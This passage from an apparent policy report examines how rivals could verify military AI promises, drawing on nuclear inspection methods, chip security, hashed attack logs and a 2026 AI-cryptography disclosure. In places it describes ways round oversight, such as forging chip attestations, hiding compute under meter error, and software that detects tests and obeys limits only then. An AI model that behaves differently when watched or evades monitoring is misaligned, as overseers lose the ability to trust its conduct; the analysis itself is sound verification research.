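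Governments may hold back because an inspection that finds nothing would embarrass the accuser and help clear a country that had used its five days to hide evidence. They may also fear that the accused country would request an inspection in return. Inspectors have rehearsed managed access but have never used it with a hostile host in a real challenge inspection. The right to request one may still deter some cheating, though that is hard to measure.

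### Preparing secret sites for foreign visitors

The Department of Defense's *DoD Treaty Inspection Readiness Program (DTIRP)* (2009) describes the Pentagon's long-running program to prepare its sites for inspectors. A base commander or defense contractor who expects foreign visitors can ask for an assistance team, which the Defense Threat Reduction Agency recruits and trains. The team advises on what visitors might learn and how to prevent it. The National Security Agency can lend specialists in protecting computer systems, and the Defense Intelligence Agency can lend people who know what a foreign government is looking for.

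The same agency has also run inspections abroad. Wasil and colleagues trace its inspection work to an office the Pentagon created in 1988, which trained American inspectors and escorted Russian ones around American bases. Americans who have inspected Russian missile bases should be good at predicting what Russian inspectors would notice at American ones.

The program reaches SAPs through the under secretary of defense for policy. Under the 2009 instruction, that official advises the offices that run SAPs and the SAP Oversight Committee on protective measures, so that the teams' help is adequate for secret sites. The central SAP office also has input on training. Several other offices in the instruction have since changed their names or duties, but the Department of Defense kept the under secretary's role in its 2024 directive.

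The under secretary also tells the program what positions the United States is taking in arms control talks. This could be useful if the country ever negotiated an agreement that touched on SAPs, because the same office would know which secrets were at stake and what American diplomats were about to offer. It could equally lead the office to object early and repeatedly. No public rule requires the under secretary to work out how much an inspector would have to see before believing that a SAP site was innocent.

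### Information barriers

Managed access works poorly when the object the inspector wants to examine is itself secret. A future treaty might require countries to dismantle nuclear warheads, not just take them off missiles. Inspectors would then need to know that a sealed container held a real warhead and not scrap metal. They could check by measuring its radiation, but the measurements could also reveal how to build a warhead.

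An information barrier is a machine that takes the measurement, analyzes it inside a sealed box and shows only the answer, typically a green light for yes or a red one for no. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, describe two versions:

- **Attribute method:** the machine checks properties that the two sides have agreed on, such as whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium.
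- **Template method:** the machine compares the object's radiation with that of a warhead that inspectors already trust.

The attribute method is simpler, but the host knows exactly what it takes to pass. If the threshold were two kilograms of plutonium, a cheating host could put slightly more than that in a container and keep the real warhead. The template method is harder to fool, but the machine must handle a detailed, highly classified record of a real weapon.

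Both sides also have to agree on a fixed question. A single green light for "more than two kilograms" reveals little, but an inspector who could raise the threshold to three, then four, then five would soon know roughly how much plutonium the design uses.

The harder problem is the machine itself, because each side has a reason to tamper with it. The host worries that the inspectors have hidden a memory chip or a transmitter inside, and it will not let them take home a machine that has measured a real warhead. The machine therefore stays with the host, where someone could rig it to show green whatever is in the container. A rigged machine might give correct results during tests and false ones only during inspections. The host needs to check that the machine leaks nothing and the inspectors need to check that its results are correct, but the checks that would reassure either side also give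 that side a chance to alter the machine.

The neutron detectors used under New START raised a small version of this problem. The side that did not own the detectors could buy or examine a sample of each model first, and could partly take apart the sets intended for inspections. The sets were then kept at the airport in tamper-proof containers, and the inspectors chose which to use. But those detectors only had to show that an object wasn't nuclear, and a host has far more to fear from a machine that records a warhead's design.

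Britain and Norway tested information barriers in a joint project that began in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played the country dismantling a warhead, and British experts played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead, so no real secrets were at risk. The two teams had jointly designed an information barrier simple enough for both to understand. It gave a yes or no without displaying the measurement. The inspectors could also use seals and cameras to track the object through each stage.

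The exercise left two problems unsolved. The inspectors could confirm that the object at the end was the one they had seen at the start, but not that it had ever been a weapon. And although designing the machine jointly made it easier to trust, neither side could fully rule out tampering with the particular machine they used. Britain and Norway are also close allies, and two rivals would have trusted each other's engineers much less.

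### Checking a warhead without measuring its design

An information barrier records the secret and then hides it. Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston, physicists at Princeton, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed never recording it. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. The two buckets in each pair hold the same secret number of marbles. Bob looks into nine of the pairs and finds that they match, so he can be fairly sure that the tenth does too. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals match, the bags held the same number. But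 Bob doesn't know how many marbles were in those two buckets beforehand, so he can't work out how many came from the bags.

For a warhead, bubbles take the place of the marbles. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* describes a version in which a machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a bank of detectors on the other side. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts across all the detectors would form something like an X-ray picture. Each detector is a tube of gel full of tiny droplets, which can swell into visible bubbles when struck by neutrons. The tubes contain no electronics for either side to tamper with. The bubbles stay in the gel, so the host can add some before the inspection by exposing a tube to neutrons.

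In an invented example for one tube, the two sides agree that an honest test should end with 1,000 bubbles, the number the tube would collect with nothing in the beam. The host knows that a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons at that spot to make 300 bubbles, so it secretly puts 700 in the tube beforehand and wraps the tube so that the inspector can't see them.

| Item in the beam | Secret preload | Bubbles added during the test | What the inspector counts |
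|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead | 700 | 300 | About 1,000 |
| Fake | 700 | 180 | About 880 |
| Genuine warhead of another design, with its own preload | 450 | 550 | About 1,000 |

The inspector learns nothing about a genuine warhead because he knows beforehand that it will give a result of 1,000. The two genuine designs in the table let through very different numbers of neutrons, but both give that result.

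Because neutrons arrive at random, the count typically varies from 1,000 by about its square root, or 32. The fake falls short by 120, almost four times that amount, so chance would very rarely produce such a gap.

The variation between tests must reveal no more about the warhead than the total does. If the host could preload the tube with exactly 700 bubbles each time, all of the variation would come from the 300 that the warhead added, and it would typically be about 17. An inspector who saw enough tests could square the 17 and get back to roughly 300. The host prevents this by using neutrons to make the preload as well, so that the 700 also varies. The combined variation is then √(300 + 700), or about 32, and would be the same for any other split of the same total.

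A cheating host could try to give the fake a different preload. If the fake adds 180 bubbles, a preload of 820 brings it to 1,000. To prevent this, the inspectors also test a reference warhead, perhaps one they have picked from a missile on duty. The host brings two wrapped tubes, and the inspectors decide at the last moment which to use on which object. If the host has prepared one tube with 700 and one with 820, there is an even chance that the inspectors will swap them. The reference warhead would then show 1,120 and the fake 880. The host's chance of passing five such tests in a row is 1 in 32. A talk by Glaser (2015) describes the inspectors as having 95 percent confidence by then.

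Glaser and colleagues tested the method in a computer simulation before anyone built it. Their target was a British test object containing 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, and the fake contained lead instead. They set the test so that 5 percent of genuine objects would fail by chance and need retesting. With 60 to 65 detectors, fewer than 1 percent of the fakes passed.

### The laboratory test

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of the method with real neutrons at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminum, arranged in a pattern under a hood, represented the warhead, with a row of seven bubble detectors behind them. The experimenters exposed each arrangement for about four minutes, repeated this ten times, and added up the bubbles in each detector. The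 target total for each detector was 1,191 bubbles.

They tested one matching pattern and four fakes. The matching pattern gave results close to the target in every position, and chance would produce deviations of that size almost half the time. Three of the fakes were obvious. One reversed the pattern from left to right, one had an extra steel cube, and one was missing a steel cube.

The fourth fake, which had an aluminum cube in place of a steel one, was a borderline case. A genuine object would deviate that much about 1.3 percent of the time. Whether inspectors should call it a fake depends on how many false alarms the two sides can accept. In a treaty covering 1,000 genuine warheads, a rule strict enough to catch this fake would also fail about 13 real ones on the first test. Philippe and colleagues suggest using a tighter standard or repeating the test.

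The experiment also revealed a little information. Part of the variation in its results came from the experimenters' measurements of the reference pattern, and the size of that variation depended slightly on the pattern. A host could make this variation as small as it liked by measuring more beforehand. The test used only one viewing angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material, so it shows that the principle works but not that the method would catch every realistic way of altering a warhead.

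The host's chance of escaping detection also depends on how many objects the inspectors test together. Philippe and colleagues consider a host that presents nine fakes alongside one real reference warhead, with preloads to match. The inspector assigns the tubes at random and has a 1 in 10 chance of pairing every tube with the object the host intended. If any are mismatched, the test still misses the cheating 10 percent of the time. The host therefore escapes with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. They think this might be low enough to deter cheating, and retesting would lower it further.

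### What the protocol cannot do

Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, which helps design American nuclear weapons, reviewed the idea and found several weaknesses. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, they point out that the test shows only that objects are the same, so ten empty containers would match each other perfectly. The test therefore depends on the reference warhead being genuine. Taking it from a missile on duty helps, since a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes. But inspectors would also have to be sure that nobody tampered with it or replaced it between inspections, possibly for years, while it remained on the host's territory.

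A failed test can also give away secrets. In the example above, an inspector who counts 880 learns that the fake lets through 120 fewer neutrons than the real design at that spot. Glaser and his coauthors present this as an advantage, because a host that cheats puts its own secrets at risk. But an honest host could also reveal secrets by accident. If the neutron source failed to switch on, the inspector would count the 700 bubbles of the preload, subtract them from 1,000 and have the secret number. Marleau and colleagues warn that even small errors in lining up the warhead could leak information gradually over many tests.

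Repeating the test is also much slower than in cryptography, where two computers can exchange many rounds of questions in seconds. Each measurement of a warhead might take tens of minutes to hours, so Marleau and colleagues doubt that inspectors could make many more than a few dozen per object. A host might also fail a test on purpose. Marleau and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who said he wanted his neighbors to think he had nuclear weapons.

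The reviewers liked the inspector's last-minute choice of equipment and thought it could help with other kinds of measurement too. Marleau later developed his own zero-knowledge method, CONFIDANTE, which lets the inspector follow the measurement as it happens without seeing sensitive data, according to Sandia Lab News. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) describes another such method, which uses slower neutrons to compare the nuclear material itself. Its evidence comes from computer simulations of simple shapes such as a hollow sphere.

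No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier or a zero-knowledge protocol on a real warhead. The United States and Russia never agreed to count warheads in storage, where such methods would be most useful. Since February, they have also had no treaty that lets them count warheads on missiles.

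## How much of this would work for military AI?

Inspection works best for AI when breaking a promise takes thousands of chips and several months. It works less well for rules about how soldiers use a weapon, because the soldiers can change the software after the inspectors leave. It hardly works at all for a discovery such as the cipher flaw.

| What the promise covers | What an inspector could measure | What would leak | How a cheat could hide |
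|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chips, their power use and samples of their work | Where the data centers are, and perhaps parts of the model | Build a secret data center, or run a secret job among declared ones |
| Rules for using a weapon | Records of individual attacks | How well the sensors work, and the army's tactics and mistakes | Fake a record before sealing it, or change the software later |
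| AI-derived capabilities | Almost nothing | Often the advantage itself | Say nothing |

### Large training runs

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of expensive, specialized chips that use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's use of such chips. Mauricio Baker also wrote the study of nuclear inspections described earlier. The AI paper draws on 18 expert interviews and covers only work that runs thousands of high-end chips for several months.

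Each state would declare its large groups of AI chips and what it ran on them. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

- The chips really did the declared work.
- The declared work obeys the agreed rule.
- Known data centers did no other large job.
- The state has no large data center that it left out.

A state that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest of these checks. If inspectors could catch 90 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden data centers, it would build a hidden data center, and the whole system would have only a 20 percent chance of catching it. In the earlier example, Beijing needed a 75 percent chance of detection before it could rely on an American promise.

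Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each could in principle cover all four points:

| Layer | How it could expose a cheat | How a cheat could beat it | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips keep signed records of what they ran | Exploit a flaw in the chip | Some features exist, but experts can probably hack them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips doesn't fit the declared work | Encrypt the data, or use links without taps | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
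| Power meters and similar sensors | The chips do more work than the state declared | Keep the secret job within the measurement error | Needs research, new devices and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | An employee reports a violation | Use a small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Employees contradict one another | Rehearse the answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking reveal the work | Good counterintelligence | Already in use |

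Several imperfect layers of verification could still add up to a useful system. If two layers each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a hidden data center, and they failed for unrelated reasons, together they would have a 75 percent chance. A whistleblower program and a power meter would probably fail for unrelated reasons, but whistleblowing and interviews might both fail because the staff were loyal.

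### Checks inside the chip

Many chips already have secure boot, which stops them from starting with unapproved system software. The approved software could record every job the chip runs. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run a program on data that neither can see in full.

Suppose the Pentagon promised not to train a large model on weapons data. It could load its encrypted training data onto a chip, and Beijing could load an encrypted test. The chip would run the test and release only a signed "pass" or "fail", much like the information barriers for warheads. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running confidential safety tests on AI.

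But the Pentagon would own the chip and control the building around it, so the security would have to hold up against the Pentagon's own engineers. *TEE.fail* (2025) shows how hard that is. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They could then forge the evidence that an AI job on Nvidia chips was running under protection. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the Pentagon would have in its own data center.

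Engineers usually can't fix flaws in a chip's hardware after it leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million high-end chips, about as many as Nvidia shipped to data centers in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Even new chips wouldn't reassure Beijing if it suspected their American designers of adding a back door.

### Checks from outside the chip

Separate devices avoid some of these problems because the two sides can design them together and attach them to chips already in use.

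To check a declared training run, inspectors could ask for copies of the model that the developer saved during training. They would pick a stretch of training at random and repeat it on computers they trust. If the declaration is accurate, the result should be close to the next saved copy. A dishonest developer might fabricate copies for a run that never happened, and researchers don't yet have a complete defense against this.

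Repeating a sample of the declared work also can't show that the chips did nothing else. Power meters could help, since chips that draw more electricity than the declared work needs may be running a second job. But if the meters were accurate only to within 5 percent, the operator of a site with 100,000 chips could hide work on 5,000 of them, enough for a large training run.

Network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, could be more precise. But manufacturers often build the fastest links into the same package as the chips, so tapping all the traffic would require redesigning the hardware. The host would also have to leave the data unencrypted or share the key.

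To let inspectors analyze all this without stealing it, Baker and colleagues suggest small computer centers that both sides guard. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers. The host would control the room around them, search people on their way out, block radio signals and limit how much information leaves. An AI system could do the inspecting and follow up odd results as a human expert would, and the two sides could erase its memory afterward. AI has become much better at such technical work since 2025, but each government would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the model.

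### People who might talk

Large training runs involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. For a team of ten, it would be about 10 percent.

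A SAP would further reduce the chance that someone reports a violation, because few people have access and an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret weapon would normally be committing a crime. A whistleblower program would need a legal exception for reporting treaty violations, narrow enough that employees could not use it to disclose other secrets. AI may also do more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation. People would still have to build and maintain the data center, though construction workers may not know what it is for.

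### Hidden data centers and small models

Satellites can photograph large buildings and, with infrared cameras, detect their heat. A state could respond by building underground or underwater, or by spreading the training over many smaller sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as useful extras that could not work alone. Hiding a data center is also risky, because few companies know how to build one underwater and their employees might talk.

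Following the chips may work better than searching for buildings. Inspectors would use serial numbers, visits and perhaps cameras to check a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction. A state that moved thousands of chips to a secret site would have to explain why they were missing. Chips that states already own are a serious gap, especially if some are in SAP facilities that inspectors may not enter.

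Such a system could miss the drone swarm, whose software has to recognize vehicles and coordinate flight. That may take far less computing than a frontier model. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI "may often suffice" for narrow military uses. The Pentagon could also take a commercial model whose training passed every inspection and adapt it on a few machines.

The problem will grow as chips improve and developers learn to do more with less computing. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models and give governments time to prepare defenses before others catch up. They don't expect it to keep any particular ability out of reach forever. Verification of this kind could reassure Beijing about a race for superintelligent AI, but much less about the swarm.

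### Did a person approve the attack?

Suppose Washington has the swarm and promises that an officer will approve every attack. Beijing would learn little from inspecting the drones, since a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not. Inspecting the software would help only until the next update, because the Pentagon could show inspectors a version that waits for approval and replace it that night.

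Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed checking records of attacks instead, in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Their scheme relies on a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file and that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. Applied to the swarm, the scheme would run roughly as follows:

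1. For each attack, the system records what the officer saw, what he or she ordered, and when.
2. The Pentagon calculates the record's hash and promptly gives it to an international body. It keeps the record itself secret.
3. If China later questions an attack, the Pentagon hands over that one record.
4. The international body calculates the hash again. If it matches, nobody has altered the record since the Pentagon sealed it.

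Each record should also include a long random number. Otherwise an inspector who could guess most of the contents might try every likely version until one produced the right hash.

As with the missile inspections, the host has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose. Suppose the swarm carries out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them without an officer's approval. If the Pentagon has sealed honest records, inspectors who open 50 at random have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one violation. China could also ask about attacks on its own forces, which it would already know about.

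Opening a record would expose how well the sensors work and what the officer could see through smoke or jamming. It might also reveal a mistake that killed civilians, which the Pentagon may want to hide even if it had kept its promise. A neutral body could examine the record and report only whether an officer had approved the attack. Even if no records are opened, the number of hashes shows roughly how many attacks took place, unless the Pentagon mixes in hashes of dummy records.

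A hash shows only that a record has not changed since someone sealed it. The Pentagon could program the swarm to record and seal a false approval. It could also leave an attack out of the record and, if China asked, say an ordinary missile was responsible. Even an accurate record may describe very weak human control. An officer who approves 30 targets a minute has two seconds for each. The log would show 30 approvals, but it would at least give China evidence that they were a formality.

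Rivals also can't learn from sealed logs how the swarm will behave in a future war. The logs available before a war come from exercises, where a state gives up little by keeping its promise, and logs from the war itself would come too late.

Secure boot could in theory make later changes harder by preventing the swarm from running any software that an international body had not approved. No army is likely to accept that in wartime, when it may have to respond overnight to a new form of jamming. Under a milder version, the Pentagon would give inspectors the hash of the software it had shown them, so they could check on later visits whether it had changed. But even honest armies update their software constantly, and because most of the changes would be harmless, Beijing would get repeated false alarms.

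### A discovery that nobody can count

A warhead is in one place at a time, so inspectors can count warheads and watch the exits of the building that holds them. A discovery such as the cipher flaw is knowledge, so people who have read about it still know it after the paper is destroyed, and guarding a building doesn't stop a second team from finding it again.

Finding it may also leave almost no trace. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how one of the company's models found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. The research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. A system built to detect thousands of chips running for months would miss work this brief.

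Anthropic could publish the attack because nobody was using HAWK to protect real systems. In December 2026 the public learned of discoveries that affected systems in use, and the companies and the US government said much less about them.

### The December 2026 disclosure

On December 2, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA's guidance also told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them widely used to secure websites.

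Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government, then consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US post-quantum standards, and that they now planned to move to those standards themselves in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

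The companies did not name the affected algorithms. They also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and restricted access to the findings.

Some outsiders learned more than the public did. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but could not give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two very common methods, was affected. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) collects his remarks and other early reactions. Prince's advice may have been deliberately broad. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used version of RSA, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

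Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He would not name the algorithms, and said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret should go to the NSA. Whitehouse also expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and not to reach ordinary criminals, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, a report for the news site The Record.

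### What Beijing could conclude

A Chinese official could reasonably believe the weaknesses are real. Two competing companies and two governments said so, and the companies are spending money to replace their own systems. Britain's confirmation is weaker evidence than it seems, because Britain is a close ally and heard about the discovery from Washington. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is valid suggests British experts examined it, but he did not describe any independent test.

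The official could also conclude that other laboratories might find the same weaknesses, since two already had. Anthropic and OpenAI similarly note that American labs are not the only ones doing such research.

Most of what Beijing would want to know about American restraint is still hidden:

- **How long has Washington known?** Without the dates, Beijing can't tell whether the NSA had a week or several months to use the weaknesses before the warning. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, also raises the question of whether the agency knew of them before the companies did.
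- **Has anyone used them?** The official statements that there is no immediate threat to the public do not rule out spying on a foreign government.
- **Are there others?** Disclosing one discovery does not show that Washington isn't keeping a second.

The warning looks like a kind of restraint, but a government with no interest in reassuring China might well have issued it too. A government that wanted only to read other countries' messages would have kept quiet rather than advise the whole world to replace its cryptography. But Washington also had to protect its own networks, and it could hardly ask thousands of operators to make the change without other governments noticing. Two companies already knew about the problem, so the secret might not have lasted anyway.

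The United States may also keep much of its advantage after the warning. The NSA noted that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption, and American agencies could do the same. Even if China changed its cryptography tomorrow, the messages it sent last year could still be readable.

China can protect its future messages without knowing what the weaknesses are, but this still requires some trust, because the NSA, which is recommending the replacement, also breaks foreign codes. Two days before its warning, Anthropic published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the new standards. The companies say that work is unrelated to the weaknesses, and Whitehouse said it was "not in the same ballpark". An official who remembers how American intelligence deceived the Soviet Union about germ weapons might still wonder whether the NSA was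 steering China toward standards it could already break. China could reduce this worry by testing the standards itself or using its own.

By December 7 the NSA had also halted the companies' AI cryptography research and proposed rules for future work, according to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites. This could be a sensible precaution against dangerous discoveries, but Beijing could also see it as a step toward moving the research into classified programs, where the next discovery might not be announced.

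### Proving a flaw exists is the easy part

The United States could prove that it had found a serious flaw without revealing how its attack worked. If the attack were fast enough, Chinese experts could create a new secret key and challenge the Americans to forge a message signed with it. A correct forgery would show that the attack worked, though it would also reveal which algorithm was weak.

Smaller advances are harder to check. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can test the code for an attack that runs in a few hours. When an attack only makes codebreaking somewhat faster and is still too slow to run in full, experts have to examine the mathematics. A computer-checked proof helps, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem describes the real attack.

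These methods prove that a state has a capability, but a promise of restraint usually requires proof that the state lacks the capability or isn't using it. The Americans could fail China's challenge on purpose, and no test can show that they know no more than they reveal. The zero-knowledge methods for warheads don't help, because they compare objects that the host has agreed to present.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

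A state that secretly moves a warhead leaves one fewer in the original place, but it can secretly copy a trained model, perhaps onto a few disk drives, and still have the original. Baker and colleagues propose counting chips instead, because chips can't be copied like software and a state needs many of them to run a powerful model at scale. Secure chips might also keep a model encrypted so that it runs only on other approved chips. Neither method would do much about a small model already inside a drone.

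Civilian and military AI also use the same hardware, which is one reason Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in their "dead zone". Verification researchers therefore want to check the computing work rather than inspect the building, using confidential tests that show only whether the work obeys the rule. If the tests were secure, a state could keep civilian and military jobs on the same machines. Until then, the trade-off between transparency and security remains.

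The third difference is that military AI has no agreed reference object. Warhead inspectors can take a reference warhead from a missile on duty, but Washington and Beijing have no agreed example of a permitted or forbidden swarm. Software is much easier to compare than warheads because identical files have identical hashes. However, a trivial change to a forbidden swarm's software would give it a new hash.

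Inspectors could instead test how the software behaves. If the swarm obeyed its limits in all of 1,000 realistic, independent trials, they could be about 95 percent confident that it would break them less than 0.3 percent of the time under similar conditions, which would still allow up to 30 violations in 10,000 attacks. War would also bring conditions that nobody had tested, and a dishonest developer could write software that recognizes tests and obeys the limits only during them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet know how to write technical rules that reliably capture what they want to prevent.

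Baker's earlier study gives a more hopeful answer. He argues that nuclear verification also began with weak systems, and that governments built each of the strongest ones on a weaker predecessor. American and Soviet inspectors visited medium-range missiles before the more important long-range ones. The two countries also told each other where their nuclear bases were, so sharing the locations of data centers may be possible, although the threat of sabotage makes it riskier. Baker estimates that inspecting large AI training could cost about as much as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, or less.

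His argument is persuasive for large data centers, but it depends on years of preparation, including developing secure ways to inspect chips and building a limited early system that governments could expand after a crisis. Most of that work has barely begun. Baker and colleagues reviewed the technical problems in early 2025 and found that most were receiving little or no attention. The largest dedicated effort they identified, on devices that would monitor AI chips, had received $4.1 million in grants the year before.

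## Which oversight reforms could reassure a rival, and what would each reveal?

Inspectors can check so little military AI directly that a state that wants rivals to believe its promises may have to rely on its own overseers. American lawmakers can examine secret programs that Chinese inspectors will not be allowed to see. If China had good reason to believe those lawmakers, congressional oversight could provide some of the assurance of an inspection while revealing far fewer secrets.

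### Can a rival learn from another country's overseers?

Schultz studied a similar question about threats in *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* (1998), modeling a government that threatens a rival while an opposition party decides whether to support the threat. Levy and Mabe explain the reasoning in *Politically Motivated Opposition to War* (2004). Both parties want to win elections, and voters reward successful wars and punish failed ones. An opposition that expects victory supports the threat to share the credit, while one that expects disaster opposes it to benefit from voters' anger later. A rival who listens to both parties can therefore tell a serious threat from a bluff more easily than one who hears only the government.

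There is some evidence that foreign governments do respond this way. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, used data on military disputes from 1816 to 1980 to compare two theories. One is that democracy mainly makes war politically risky for leaders, so their threats should seem less credible and targets should resist more often. The other is that democracy mainly reveals what leaders intend, so targets should resist less often. Targets of democracies resisted less often, and the effect was as large as that of the threatening state being a major power instead of a minor one. Schultz also tested whether democracies had simply picked on countries that were likely to give way, and tentatively ruled this out.

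An opposition has a harder time vouching for a promise about a secret program. Schultz's model assumes that the opposition knows what the government knows, and Levy and Mabe point out that this assumption can fail when information is classified. In 1982, leaders of Israel's opposition Labor party gave qualified support to a limited operation that would go 25 miles into Lebanon. The government had deceived them about its plans, and four days later its forces went past that line toward Beirut. Similarly, if the Pentagon misled an American senator about a drone swarm, the senator could falsely assure Beijing, in good faith, that it did not exist.

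The opposition also needs a reason to speak up. American voters would probably be furious with a president who let a computer launch nuclear missiles, so any politician who exposed such a program could expect to benefit. Voters might care much less about a secret swarm meant for a war with China, and a senator who exposed it could look disloyal. Domestic politics therefore makes some promises of restraint much more credible than others.

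Members of Congress who learn about a SAP must keep it secret, but the Constitution gives them some protection from prosecution if they reveal it in a hearing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for doing so. A lawmaker who did the same with a SAP could still lose access to secrets and a committee seat, and few have taken that risk.

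*After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026) recounts that Democrats, the opposition party, won both chambers of Congress on November 3. From January they will run the defense committees. Few additional people will learn of waived programs, because the senior members of both parties on those committees already know about them. But Democrats will be able to call hearings and withhold funding. Beijing can watch whether they complain about secret AI. If they don't, Beijing will have trouble telling whether they found nothing wrong or are keeping a secret.

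Colaresi (2012), in *A Boom with Review*, studied oversight that works after the fact. He collected data on which democracies have freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislatures with power to investigate, and a free press. These institutions let a government keep secrets while citizens expect to learn later whether it abused them. He then compared how these democracies did in international disputes, using a model that gives each state a strength score. A state with a score of 2 has a 2/(2 + 1), or 67 percent, chance of beating a state with a score of 1. Democracies with effective oversight were more likely to win and inflicted more casualties on their enemies.

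This is good evidence that oversight need not weaken a country, which answers a common objection to reform, but it does little to reassure a rival. *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018) summarizes Colaresi's later work, which also linked such oversight to higher military spending and more public support for military action. If citizens trust their government more because they expect to see the files someday, the government can do more in secret in the meantime. Chinese leaders might reasonably conclude that good oversight makes the Pentagon more dangerous as well as more law-abiding.

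American overseers may not give high priority to a promise made to Beijing. They want the United States to be strong, and some would rather have the swarm than a ban on it. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 emphasizes human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of such technology. Helga Hernes, who once headed the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, noted in a review of Colaresi's book that such committees mostly watch for surveillance of their own citizens and rarely deal with foreign policy.

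Officials can also get around overseers. Amy Zegart studied congressional supervision of American intelligence ten years after the September 11 attacks and found that officials had withheld information about controversial programs. She also blamed Congress for its limited expertise and weak control over intelligence budgets. Finn describes the tools that American and British officials use to stop or delay the release of incriminating records. A rival cannot assume that every democracy supervises its armed forces closely. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) reports that oversight varies widely even among countries with the same type of government, and many countries have no dedicated defense committee.

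### Testing the reforms on a nuclear pledge

Suppose the United States promises that no AI system can order a nuclear launch. Seven reforms could support this promise. For each, it helps to ask what Beijing could observe, how a cheating government could fake that evidence, and what secrets the reform would reveal.

The earlier belief calculation can also show roughly how much each reform would help. Beijing already has some reason to believe this promise, since few leaders would want to hand over that decision. Suppose it is 80 percent confident, or odds of 4 to 1 that the promise is true. New evidence multiplies those odds by the chance of seeing it if the United States is honest, divided by the chance of seeing it if the United States is cheating. Because a mistake could be catastrophic, suppose Beijing wants to be 95 percent sure, or 19 to 1. It then needs evidence that is almost five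 times as likely if the United States is honest as if it is cheating.

| Reform | What Beijing could observe | How a cheat could fake it | What it would leak | Belief afterward, from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ban that names waived programs | The law and the vote | Break the law in secret | Almost nothing | 86% |
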